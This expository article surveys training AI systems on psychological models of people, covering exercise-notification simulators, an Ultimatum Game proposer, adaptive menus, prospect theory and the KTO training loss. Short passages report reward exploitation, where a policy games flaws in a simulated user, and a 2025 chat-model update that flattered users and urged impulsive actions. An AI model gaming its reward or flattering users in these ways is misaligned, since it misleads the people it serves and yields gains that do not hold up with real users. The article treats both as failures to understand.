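# Training AI on Psychological Models of People Instead of Live Feedback

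## How a model of a person can stand in for a person in training

AI systems that deal with people, such as chat assistants, tutoring programs and exercise apps, usually learn from people's reactions to them. Those reactions are slow and expensive to collect, and collecting them exposes people to a system that does not yet work well. Some researchers therefore use a human model, meaning any program that stands in for a person, for part or all of the training. Many candidates come from psychology, where researchers have written equations for how people weigh risks, gather evidence before a decision, forget what they have learned and infer one another's goals, and have tested many of these equations in experiments. A system can practise on such a model as often as its developers like, but only a trial with live people can show whether its skill carries over to them.

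### How reinforcement learning works

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. After each action the thermostat receives a reward, the number that training is meant to maximize: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 if not. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. At first the policy is essentially random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training shifts the policy towards actions that earned reward, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold and leave the heater off when it is warm.

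Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The designer's intentions affect this sum only through the reward, so if the reward measures them badly, a policy can raise the sum while doing less of what the designer intended.

Developers of chat assistants use a variant of this scheme. The state is the user's message, and the action is a whole reply. The reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that the developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies.

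### Why live people are a bottleneck

Training a policy on live people is difficult, if only because of the number of trials it can take. In *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy that decides every hour of the day whether an exercise app should send its user a notification to go for a run. Each round of training covers a week, and the stable policy they describe comes from round 16,000, so a single live user would have needed more than 300 years to provide that much experience. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish trained a bargaining agent for 10,000 trials, even though it had only eleven possible offers.

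Developers also rarely train a policy only once. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2025) built a system that monitors a person doing mental arithmetic and decides, for each problem, whether to show a progress bar that creates time pressure. Training its policy took about 50,000 problems. A volunteer in their study answered 200 test problems in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, so one training run on live people would have taken about 250 sessions. Each change to the learning algorithm's settings would have required another run with new volunteers.

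Human feedback is also expensive. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that one human judgement between two replies costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by a language model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and typically delivers its data in weekly batches over six weeks. This delay can make the data less useful, because preference data work best when people have rated the output of the current model or a closely related one, and the developers may be working on a different model by the time the last batch arrives.

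Training on live people can also harm or at least annoy them, because a policy acts more or less at random early in training. After 100 simulated weeks, Wang and colleagues' notification policy was still sending its whole weekly allowance of notifications in the first days of the week, some at very bad moments for a run. A participant in a later live trial of the same approach said that each badly timed reminder prompts the thought "Now I can't", and "that feels like giving up."

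Feedback from live users has faults too, even in finished products, so a human model does not have to outperform a perfect alternative. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 that left ChatGPT validating users' doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal.

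### Partner, judge and interpreter

A human model can act as a partner or a judge in training. In the partner role, it produces the behaviour that the policy encounters during training, much as a friend might help someone prepare for a job interview by playing the interviewer, asking questions, looking unconvinced and following up. In the judge role, it scores what the policy does, as the friend would by marking each rehearsed answer out of ten, and these scores supply the reward.

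Errors in the human model affect training differently in the two roles. A poor partner gives the policy practice with a kind of person who does not exist, though the scoring may still be sound. In the notification example, the simulated runner is a partner, and the reward is simply the number of runs it takes. A poor judge corrupts the reward itself. Scoring with a model instead of people is already routine, since the reward model behind a chat assistant is a human model in the judge role. The question for chat assistants is what sort of model to use. *StudentSim* (2026) extends the judge role to tutoring by training a simulated student on an individual learner's records and using it to produce an AI tutor's reward.

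The friend could also help during the real interview by explaining through an earpiece what the interviewer seems to want. In this third use, the human model interprets what live people do and doesn't replace anyone. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021), a review for engineers, distinguishes two kinds of model. A forward model starts from a person's beliefs and goals and predicts an action, which is what a partner has to do. An inverse model starts from the action and infers the beliefs and goals that would explain it.

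### What human models are built from

A cognitive model consists of explicit equations or steps from a psychological theory, with a few parameters that researchers fit to experiments. A simple example is a model of how people choose between gambles, where a gamble pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ. Under expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, the chance that a person picks a gamble is proportional to exp(Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)), where u(x) is how much the person values the amount x. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory because people do not behave this way. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with π(pᵢ) to account for how people distort probabilities, and it values gains and losses differently. Researchers fit the model by finding the shapes of u and π.

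A fitted network is a neural network that predicts choices without using the formula. It takes in the description of both gambles and outputs the probability of each choice, and researchers train it on recorded human decisions. Whether it predicts better than the theory depends on how many decisions they have. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition that provided 90 pairs of gambles for training, in which psychological models mostly outperformed standard machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning came out ahead. On a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories did equally well with far less data. Theory can therefore make up for missing data, which is useful in tasks where few decisions have been recorded.

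The newest kind is a language model, trained on text and given a written description of the person it should imitate. Its appeal is that it can hold a conversation. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older rule-based models of students as interpretable and well grounded in theory, but dependent on a lot of hand-built structure and hard to extend to open-ended subjects. *StudentSim* makes a similar point about knowledge tracing models, which predict a student's answers from past ones. These models match learners as a population but can't take a tutor's words as input. A role-playing language model can, but there is much less reason to believe that it reacts as a student would. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data, that human data are noisy but have little bias and synthetic data are the reverse, applies here. Drawing more samples averages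 out noise but does not remove bias.

Many working systems combine psychological theory with learned components. Xu and Zhang base their simulated user's decisions on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. They use learned components to model how the progress bar speeds or slows that process.

### Where a model holds and where it fails

Ho and Griffiths report that engineers regularly ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behaviour in a form they can plug in, and that no such model exists. Existing models have a validated domain, meaning the tasks, people and conditions in which researchers have checked a model's predictions against human data. Xu and Zhang's simulated user has a narrow domain. They fitted it to 25,000 arithmetic problems, in a setting where people were asked to put accuracy before speed, and its predicted response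 times were off by 30 per cent on average. The domain does not include people who are asked to hurry or who face a different task.

Training tends to make a policy exploit whatever errors remain in the human model. This is called model exploitation, and the reward gained from it does not carry over to people. For example, if a simulated runner never tires of notifications, a policy can collect more reward by sending more of them, and its score in the simulator will not show the problem.

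The main test of a policy trained on a human model is how well it works with real people. Xu and Zhang tested their policy on 79 volunteers. Response times fell by 5.3 per cent when the policy controlled the progress bar and by 1.1 per cent when the bar appeared at random, with no difference in accuracy. The 5.3 per cent reduction is about half of the 10.5 per cent target that the same policy had reached in simulation, although the comparison is rough because the target came from an earlier group of participants.

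### The proposal to pre-train on cognitive models

*Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a short position paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues from March 2021, sets out the general case for this kind of training. It addresses the "cold start" problem, in which an untrained policy must interact with users many times before it is useful to them. Other researchers had shortened that period by learning a first policy from historical records. But such records are expensive to collect for a specific task, and they often lack counterfactuals, such as who would have gone running if they had received a message. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers build a simulated user from a cognitive model and train a policy on it before putting the policy in front of real users.

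For their first example, an exercise app, Wang and colleagues had records of about 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch users, with the time and weather for each. The records didn't show how anyone responds to a notification, so that part of the simulator came from theory. A notification raises the accessibility of running in the simulated user's memory to its maximum, and the accessibility then falls by 20 per cent at each step. A separate urge to run drops after a run and slowly recovers. The simulator turns these two quantities into a chance of running, then multiplies it by P(C|A)/P(C), which is how common the present hour and weather are among recorded runs, divided by how common they are in general. This ratio raises the chance on a fine Sunday morning and lowers it on a wet, windy evening.

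The policy earned a reward of 1 for each run and could send at most 14 notifications a week. It produced more runs than three schedules that ignored context, such as one that sent messages at noon and four every day. It learned to send messages in good weather and at good hours, and to avoid sending them right after a run. But the people were simulated, and the simulator had no variable for irritation, so a message could only help. The cap was the restraint on the policy's messaging. Another version, trained without the cap for 15,000 rounds, lost much of its reward once the cap was imposed, presumably because it had come to rely on frequent messages.

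A very small live test followed. In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application*, Wang, Sporrel and colleagues (2021) gave a policy pre-trained in this way to seven people for one week. It sent 79 reminders, of which the participants clicked 18. They went for six walks or runs, four of them within five hours of a reminder. This is weak evidence that the reminders prompted exercise, because at about eleven reminders per person, the five-hour windows could cover about half of a participant's waking week, and chance alone might put three of the six inside them. The trial had no comparison group. Some participants blamed the winter weather for the poor timing, and the policy in this trial took account of the hour, the weekday and the user's calendar but not the weather.

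The other example, lane keeping, was still a plan when Zhang and colleagues wrote. They wanted a driving assistant that steps in only when the driver is distracted. A policy can hardly learn this by trial and error on real roads, so they planned to simulate the driver with ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general program for simulating human perception, attention and memory), and to introduce distracting events on a simple motorway. They would then run an experiment with people in a driving simulator. ACT-R was a sound choice. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, lists it among the most extensively validated architectures for driving and says that such models predict the specific failures that come from inattention and overload, which are the moments the assistant has to recognise. The notification simulator's central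 assumption had no comparable evidence behind it.

Zhang and colleagues caution that cognitive models by default describe an average person. A developer can measure a particular user's parameters and put them into the simulation, or let the policy keep learning while that user interacts with it. They think even a policy for the average user is much better than a cold start. In later work by Xu and Zhang, a few volunteers got no faster under a policy trained on a general model, which supports the need for some such adjustment. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) presents a method that trains on synthetic users so that it can adapt quickly to real ones, but acknowledges that suitable models may be missing for more complex interactions.

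The other caveat is that a policy is only as good as the model it was trained on. This matters most when the policy is meant to change what people think or do, because the model must then correctly describe how people respond to influence as well as how they behave without it. Zhang and colleagues recommend using empirically supported models where they exist and openly stating every untested assumption where they don't. They add that when a policy does well on a cognitive model but badly with people, the failure is still useful as a test of the model.

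## Two direct trials: a bargaining agent and an adaptive menu

The year after Zhang and colleagues' proposal, Nobandegani and colleagues called this kind of training "cognitive models as simulators" and tried it on a bargaining game. In a 2023 follow-up workshop paper, they presented the same simulations again, described the approach as "safer, cheaper, and faster" than training on people, and cited Zhang and colleagues' paper as perhaps the closest earlier work.

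### The game and the simulated responder

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below 30 per cent, and human proposers mostly offer about half. Researchers have run the game since 1982, so there is plenty of human data to check a model against.

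The simulated responder follows a theory called sample-based expected utility, which Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz (2020), in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, had already applied to this game. The responder begins with an expectation, a bell-shaped distribution of the offers it might receive, and it accepts when its estimate of

E[u(offer) − u(expectation)]

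is positive, which means that the offer looks better than what it expected. The value u(x) of an amount x is x^0.85 for a gain and −λ|x|^0.95 for a loss. The parameter λ is loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. Offers are never negative, so λ can matter only if an offer below expectation counts as a loss.

The responder estimates the average by imagining a few outcomes, and large gains and losses come to mind more often than their probability warrants. When it imagines several outcomes, the theory corrects for this by giving the over-represented ones less weight. When it imagines only one, which is the usual setting, the correction has no effect, and the responder accepts if that outcome is a gain. A higher λ makes losses larger and so more likely to come to mind, which makes the responder refuse more often.

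This theory reproduces several patterns in human play. In one experiment, people learned that the average past offer had been about 4 or about 7 euros, and those who expected less were more willing to accept a low offer, as the model predicts. In another, responders with ten seconds to decide accepted every offer above 45 per cent, while those with 100 seconds accepted every offer above 15 per cent. The model gives thresholds of 45 per cent with one sample and 22 per cent with 100, so it gets the direction of the change right but its size only roughly. Most published checks are rank correlations, which test whether the model puts acceptance rates in the right order. Training also requires the rates themselves to be accurate, because the best offer depends on them.

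The mood settings have a weaker basis. Lizotte, Nobandegani and Shultz (2021), in *Emotions in Games*, set λ to 1 for a happy responder, 2 for a neutral one, 3 for sadness, 4 for anger and 5 for disgust. They based the order of these values on experiments but chose the numbers themselves. They note that the direction of their results stays the same as long as the order does. The 2022 paper on training does not report which expectation or which values of λ it used.

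### How the proposer learns

The proposer's eleven possible offers are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the total T. It learns by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. Each trial has four steps:

1. For every possible offer a, the agent looks up how often the responder has accepted it (S) and refused it (F). Both counts start at zero.
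2. It draws a guess at the chance of acceptance from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1). For an untried offer, any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After eight acceptances and two refusals, the guesses average 0.75.
3. It multiplies each guess by u(T − a), the value of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest product.
4. It adds one to S or F for that offer, depending on the answer.

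When the agent has tried an offer only a few times, its guesses about that offer vary widely, so it occasionally guesses high and tries the offer again. With more trials, the guesses narrow and the agent settles on the offer that has worked best.

Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten such agents against a neutral responder for 10,000 trials, and the agents learned to offer half. Over 100,000 trials, they learned to offer 60 per cent to a responder in a negative mood and 40 per cent to one in a positive mood. The researchers trained the agents separately for each mood, and the algorithm has no input for the responder's mood. The 2023 sequel describes emotions as "implicit human feedback", but the only feedback the agents received was acceptance or refusal. To use these policies with people, someone would have to recognise the other person's mood and pick the matching agent.

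### Why those offers pay best

The agent's expected income from an offer is the amount it keeps if the responder accepts, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The table uses invented acceptance probabilities and a total of 100 to show how the best offer changes with the responder's mood.

| Offer | Agent keeps | Neutral: chance, income | Negative mood: chance, income | Positive mood: chance, income |
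|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.35, 24.5 | 0.10, 7.0 | 0.65, 45.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.70, 42.0 | 0.30, 18.0 | 0.93, **55.8** |
| 50 | 50 | 0.95, **47.5** | 0.65, 32.5 | 0.99, 49.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.99, 39.6 | 0.95, **38.0** | 1.00, 40.0 |
| 70 | 30 | 1.00, 30.0 | 0.99, 29.7 | 1.00, 30.0 |

With the neutral responder, raising the offer from 40 to 50 costs the agent 10 units whenever the deal goes through, but the chance of a deal rises from 0.70 to 0.95, so the agent earns more on average. Offering 60 costs another 10 units and barely improves the chance of a deal. A responder in a bad mood still refuses many even splits, so offering 60 increases the agent's average income. A happy responder accepts 40 nearly every time, so the agent has little to gain by offering more. The algorithm scores income raised to the power 0.85, which slightly favours larger offers, but the best offer in each column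 stays the same.

### Whether the agent learned fairness

Nobandegani and colleagues present their agents as learning about fairness. They call the even split a "rational, emergent behavior" that comes from dealing with an "inequality-averse" responder. But the agent's reward is only the value of the money it keeps, so the same algorithm would settle on offering nothing if the responder could not refuse. The agent also offers less to a happy responder because that responder will accept less, which few people would call fair.

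The simulated responder isn't averse to inequality either, since its formula contains no term for the proposer's share. The 2020 paper by Nobandegani and colleagues emphasizes that rejection can arise from "purely self-interested expectedutility maximization". The responder's expectation, which the researchers set, pushes the agent towards an even split. In one set of the 2020 simulations, they matched this expectation to the offers that human proposers had made. A human norm thus entered the training as data, and a responder with lower expectations would have led the agent to make lower offers.

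*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) isolates the responder's part in a similar experiment. A proposer and a responder learned together to split $10, each rewarded for the money it received. The responder came to accept any split, and the proposer learned to make unfair offers. When the researchers instead trained the responder on a language model's demonstrations of rejecting unbalanced offers, the two converged on a split of about 50:50.

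The fairness reading has some merit, since people who make fair offers may also do so to avoid refusal. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes an experiment in which Kenyan farmers most often offered 40 per cent, the offer that earned a proposer the most given how often other farmers refused. Their behaviour is consistent with self-interest, though it could also reflect a dislike of inequality. So an agent that offers half because it expects lower offers to be refused may well behave like a person. But it has learned what a particular responder will accept, and it would be unwise to count on its generosity where nobody can refuse.

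### The same agent against human acceptance rates

The 2022 paper and its sequel tested no live people, but published acceptance rates give some idea of what would have happened if they had. In the experiment that CORE Econ describes, 96 per cent of the Kenyan farmers accepted an offer of 40 per cent and 52 per cent accepted 30. A proposer facing them would keep 58 per cent of the money on average by offering 40 per cent, but only 50 by offering half. Of the American students in the same experiment, 85 per cent accepted an offer of 30 per cent, which would leave the proposer with 59.5 on average. If the agent had trained on these people, it would have learned to offer 40 per cent to the farmers and 30 to the students. The even split better matches a group in rural Missouri, where responders refused low offers more often than the farmers did and almost every proposer offered half. In experiments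 in Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half, so even 60 per cent would have been risky there.

The 60 per cent offer to a person in a bad mood looks like a mistake. The agent keeps only 40 even if the responder is certain to accept, and under its own scoring rule that beats an even split only if the responder accepts even splits less than about 83 per cent of the time (0.8^0.85 ≈ 0.83). *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (Liu, Chai and Yu, 2016) reports three experiments in which 228 participants saw a face with a particular expression before each offer. They refused near-even offers only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Sad, disgusted, angry or fearful faces raised refusals of unfair offers from 48 per cent to between 51 and 53, and happy faces made no difference. A proposer who raised the offer from 50 to 60 for such a responder would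 give up about a fifth of its income for almost no gain in acceptance.

A three-second look at a face is a mild way to change someone's mood, and stronger methods might have larger effects. The effects of mood are also less consistent in experiments than in the model. Lizotte and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which happiness raised acceptance. They also cite a 2011 study by Bonini and others as evidence that disgust lowers acceptance, but Liu and colleagues report that its participants refused fewer unfair offers in a room with a disgusting smell. Still, for 60 per cent to be the best offer, a bad mood would have to make people refuse more than one even split in six, and none of these experiments found a refusal rate close to that.

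One remedy is to train on many responders. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes training a language model on persuasion games, with a new cognitive model drawn for each episode to act as the receiver, the player to be persuaded. In one version, every receiver follows the same theory of belief revision, with two parameters drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. In the other, the theory also varies, from ideal Bayesian reasoning to motivated updating, in which people lean towards the conclusion they prefer. This variety makes it harder for a policy to depend on one receiver's peculiarities, but not harder for it to depend on an error that all the receivers share.

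### Menus adapted with models of visual search

Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system of this general kind with live users. It rearranges the items in a computer menu to make them quicker to find, but moving items can also slow users down. If an often-used command moves to the top, a user who remembers its old place will look there first and then have to search. Whether the move helps depends on how well the user knows the menu, but the software detects only clicks.

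The human model consists of three ways of searching a menu, each adapted from earlier research:

- In serial search, the user reads from top to bottom.
- In foraging search, the user reads the first item of each group and skips groups that look unrelated.
- In recall search, the user looks straight at the place where the item used to be.

The time to read an item is δ/(1 + B), where δ is the time for an unfamiliar item and B is the strength of the user's memory for that item in that place. B comes from a simplified version of the memory equation in ACT-R. Each past selection adds (time since that selection)^−0.5 to B, so frequent and recent use makes an item faster to find. When an item isn't where the simulated user expects it, the model adds a fixed penalty for surprise, and the user then searches more slowly.

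The reward for changing the menu is the predicted saving in selection time, averaged over the items and weighted by how often the user picks each one. The search models are used to calculate this reward. They are also used to simulate the user, with a new session of clicks and an update to the simulated user's memory after each visible change. Because disruption slows selection in the model, leaving the menu alone is often the best action. The notification simulator had no such penalty and relied on a cap instead.

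The system chooses changes using Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It simulates sequences of changes, such as moving an item, swapping two groups or adding a separator, then makes the first change in the most promising sequence. A menu of 15 items can have more than 500 possible changes at each step, which makes looking far ahead slow, so Todi and colleagues also trained a neural network on the search models' output to predict the reward directly. Looking ten steps ahead took 39 seconds with the full simulation, while the network took about 8 seconds at any depth.

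The system does not need to know how a given user searches. It can average the three predictions, or it can use the lowest, so that it makes a change only if the change should not hurt any of the three kinds of user. This gives some protection against a wrong model. Nobandegani and colleagues' proposer, which was trained on a single responder at a time, had no such protection.

### The menu trial with people

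In simulation the system found an improvement in 92.7 per cent of cases, but the same search models that guided the changes also scored them. In the human trial, eighteen participants aged 18 to 38 picked named items from 15-item menus under three conditions. In one the menu never changed, in another it was reordered by how often the participant had clicked each item, and in the third the planning system rearranged it. Everyone used all three, in varying order. Each condition had two menus, with three blocks of 20 selections per menu, which gave 6,480 selections across all participants. The menus changed only between blocks, so a third of the selections came before any adaptation.

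| Menu | Average selection time |
|---|---|
| Unchanging | 2,283 ms |
| Ordered by frequency of use | 2,298 ms |
| Rearranged by the planning system | 2,162 ms |

The planning system's menus were about 5 per cent faster than the unchanging ones, a statistically significant difference. Ordering by frequency gave no benefit overall. It did little harm to items near the top, but selecting items below the third position took 2,799 ms on average, against 2,454 ms with the planning system. Fifteen participants noticed that the frequency-ordered menu was changing, but only two worked out how. Participants said the reordering was confusing and kept them from remembering where things were. The search models had predicted this disruption, which a rule based on click counts does not account for.

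The gain is real, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in ordinary software. The menus started in random order, with labels such as animals and fruits, and participants complained that the unchanging version was badly grouped. A professional designer would already have grouped related items, leaving less to improve. The planning system also had a list of which items belong together. The frequency rule did not use this list, so part of the planning system's advantage may come from the list and not from the model of search. Todi and colleagues did not report how closely the predicted times matched the measured ones, or test a version that grouped the items once and then left them unchanged.

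### From predicted users back to individual ones

Todi and colleagues say their method is limited by its need for accurate models, and suggest that models learned from large sets of user data could widen its scope. Research on simulated users has since moved in that direction. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) describes user models that learn typing or menu navigation by reinforcement learning, on the theory that people do as well as their limited abilities allow. Other researchers use language models to simulate users, but the same paper cites several studies in which the language models' ratings and responses did not match people's.

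A separate group, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), has partly returned to live feedback. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* builds on their earlier system, which learned to change layouts, font sizes and colour themes using predictive models of users as its reward. In a first study with people, neither that system nor a version with added feedback from the experimenter did significantly better than an interface that never changed. The group suspected that one person's preferences did not predict everyone else's well.

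For the 2025 study, Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 33 master's students. They still used the predictive models for a baseline reward, then adjusted it based on each student's reactions to a set of prepared example changes. Students had a significantly better experience with these interfaces than with fixed ones, in both an e-learning site and a trip planner. The study measured satisfaction and engagement, so its result can't be compared directly with the seconds saved in the menu trial. It also had no group whose interface adapted using the predictive models alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' own feedback.

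## Prospect theory inside the training objective

The simulated responder in the bargaining game gave losses extra weight, as people do in prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Since 2024, researchers have also built parts of the theory into the formulas that train chat models. There, it sets how strongly each piece of feedback changes the policy, rather than simulating a person for the policy to interact with.

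### The theory and a worked gamble

In prospect theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they have now. If z is the outcome and z₀ the reference point, its subjective value is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss.

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated these parameters by asking people for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they valued the same as a gamble. The median α was 0.88, so each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25, so losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases.

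The theory also distorts probabilities, using the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. In the 1992 version, w applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6. The chance of getting at least $50 is 0.8, and w(0.8) is 0.61. The chance of getting $100 is 0.2, and w(0.2) is 0.26. The $100 prize therefore has a weight of 0.26, and the $50 prize has the remaining 0.35, much less than its actual probability.

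Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with 80 per cent probability and loses $100 with 20 per cent probability. On average it pays $60. With the 1992 estimates, the theory prices it as follows:

1. Winning has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.5, and losing has a value of −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5.
2. The weight of winning is 0.607, and the weight of losing is 0.257.
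3. The weighted values add up to about 35.0 − 33.3 = 1.7.
4. The sure amount with a value of 1.7 is about $1.80.

A person with these parameters would rather have $2 than play. The price is very sensitive to λ. It rises to nearly $7 with a λ of 2, and with a λ above 2.36 the person would refuse to play even for free. A program that uses the theory to predict one person's decisions therefore needs good estimates of that person's parameters.

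### The theory's validated domain

Most of the evidence for prospect theory comes from gambles for money in which the experimenter states the prizes and their probabilities. The basic patterns are robust in these gambles. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94 per cent of the items, though some effects were weaker.

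The theory is less impressive at making exact predictions. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) draws on people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. Neural networks learned the best possible value and weighting curves from these data, so the comparison didn't depend on anyone's choice of formula. The best version of expected utility theory predicted the majority's choice in 81.4 per cent of problems, the best version of prospect theory in 82.3 per cent, and an unrestricted network in 84.8 per cent.

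The unrestricted network did better mainly because it could take both gambles into account at once. Prospect theory values each gamble separately, but how people valued one gamble depended on what the other offered. The mixture of theories that matched this network switches between two value curves and two weighting curves depending on the pair of gambles. Only one of its value curves shows clear loss aversion, which suggests that a single λ is too simple even for gambles. The learned prospect theory also overweighted unlikely outcomes much less than applications of the theory usually do.

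People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read its probability, but too little after many rounds of choosing and seeing the result. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes models that explain this by people's reliance on the few past experiences most similar to the present one. For example, someone who recalls five uses of a product that fails one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance of recalling no failure. This limits prospect theory's use for AI systems, because people mostly learn how reliable an assistant is by using it.

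Economists also disagree about whether the distortions have much to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to price gambles and "mirrors", which looked like gambles but paid their average value for certain. The prices of both showed similar distortions, which suggests that people distort values because the calculation is hard. In a 2025 comment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied that many participants had misunderstood the task. Participants who got the comprehension questions right priced gambles much as prospect theory predicts and treated mirrors differently. If Oprea is right, presenting choices more clearly could change behaviour that is fixed in a human model.

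### Carrying a fitted model to a new setting

Prospect theory is only modestly accurate, but it has an advantage over more flexible models when the setting changes. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared prospect theory with machine learning on certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. Within a group, a random forest (a standard method that averages many decision trees) usually predicted slightly better, and prospect theory's error was 1.06 times as large on average.

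They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, measuring its error as a multiple of the lowest error any model achieved when fitted to the new group itself. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. When the groups had priced the same gambles, the methods transferred about equally well, so the random forest's worst failures seem to come more from new gambles than from new people. This matters in training because a policy searching for reward is likely to put the human model in situations the original experiments did not cover.

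A theory could also predict well because it can fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raised this possibility after finding that a three-parameter version of prospect theory achieved 95 per cent of the possible improvement over a naive baseline on one dataset. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, tested it by inventing 100 rules for pricing gambles. To keep the rules minimally sensible, they required each price to lie between the gamble's lowest and highest prize, and never to fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rose. They then fitted each model to these rules and measured its remaining error as a share of the error from using the gamble's average payout as its price.

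The three-parameter version still had 12 per cent of the error, and a two-parameter version had 58 per cent. Networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data had less than 2 per cent. Yet on real prices from 179 people, the two-parameter version predicted nearly as well as these networks, so it captures something specific about how people price gambles. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write its own program to predict the human data. In all ten runs, whether or not it could test its code, the model used a formula from the same family as prospect theory.

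### How KTO turns the value curve into a loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used prospect theory to design Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training chat models. The usual alternative at the time was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. KTO needs only single replies, each labelled good or bad. These labels are cheaper and more plentiful, since a user can provide one by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply.

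The method has four parts:

- **The implied reward** is r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. If the model has become twice as likely to write the reply, r is 0.69.
- **The reference point** z₀ is the average r over the replies that the model itself would write. It measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy overall. Sampling new replies to compute it would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch.
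- **The value** is λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good reply and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The setting β, usually 0.1, controls how soon the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad replies count.
- **The loss** for each reply is λ_D or λ_U, whichever applies, minus its value. Training minimizes the average loss.

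Suppose r is 10, z₀ is 5 and both weights are 1. A reply labeled good then has a value of σ(0.5) = 0.62 and a loss of 0.38. Training reduces the loss by making the reply more likely. If the same reply is labeled bad, its value is 0.38 and its loss is 0.62, and training makes it less likely. The reference point z₀ is meant to stop the model from reducing the loss by raising probabilities indiscriminately. If r rises for a good reply but z₀ rises by the same amount, the reply's value doesn't change.

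The curve also determines how much each example changes the model. The size of the update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when r is close to z₀. If r in the example rose from 10 to 55, the update would shrink to about one thirty-fifth of its size. The update also shrinks when r is far below z₀, so a reply labelled good has little effect if the model has become very unlikely to write it. This is useful if someone mislabelled the reply, but it can also stop the model from learning a correct example that is difficult.

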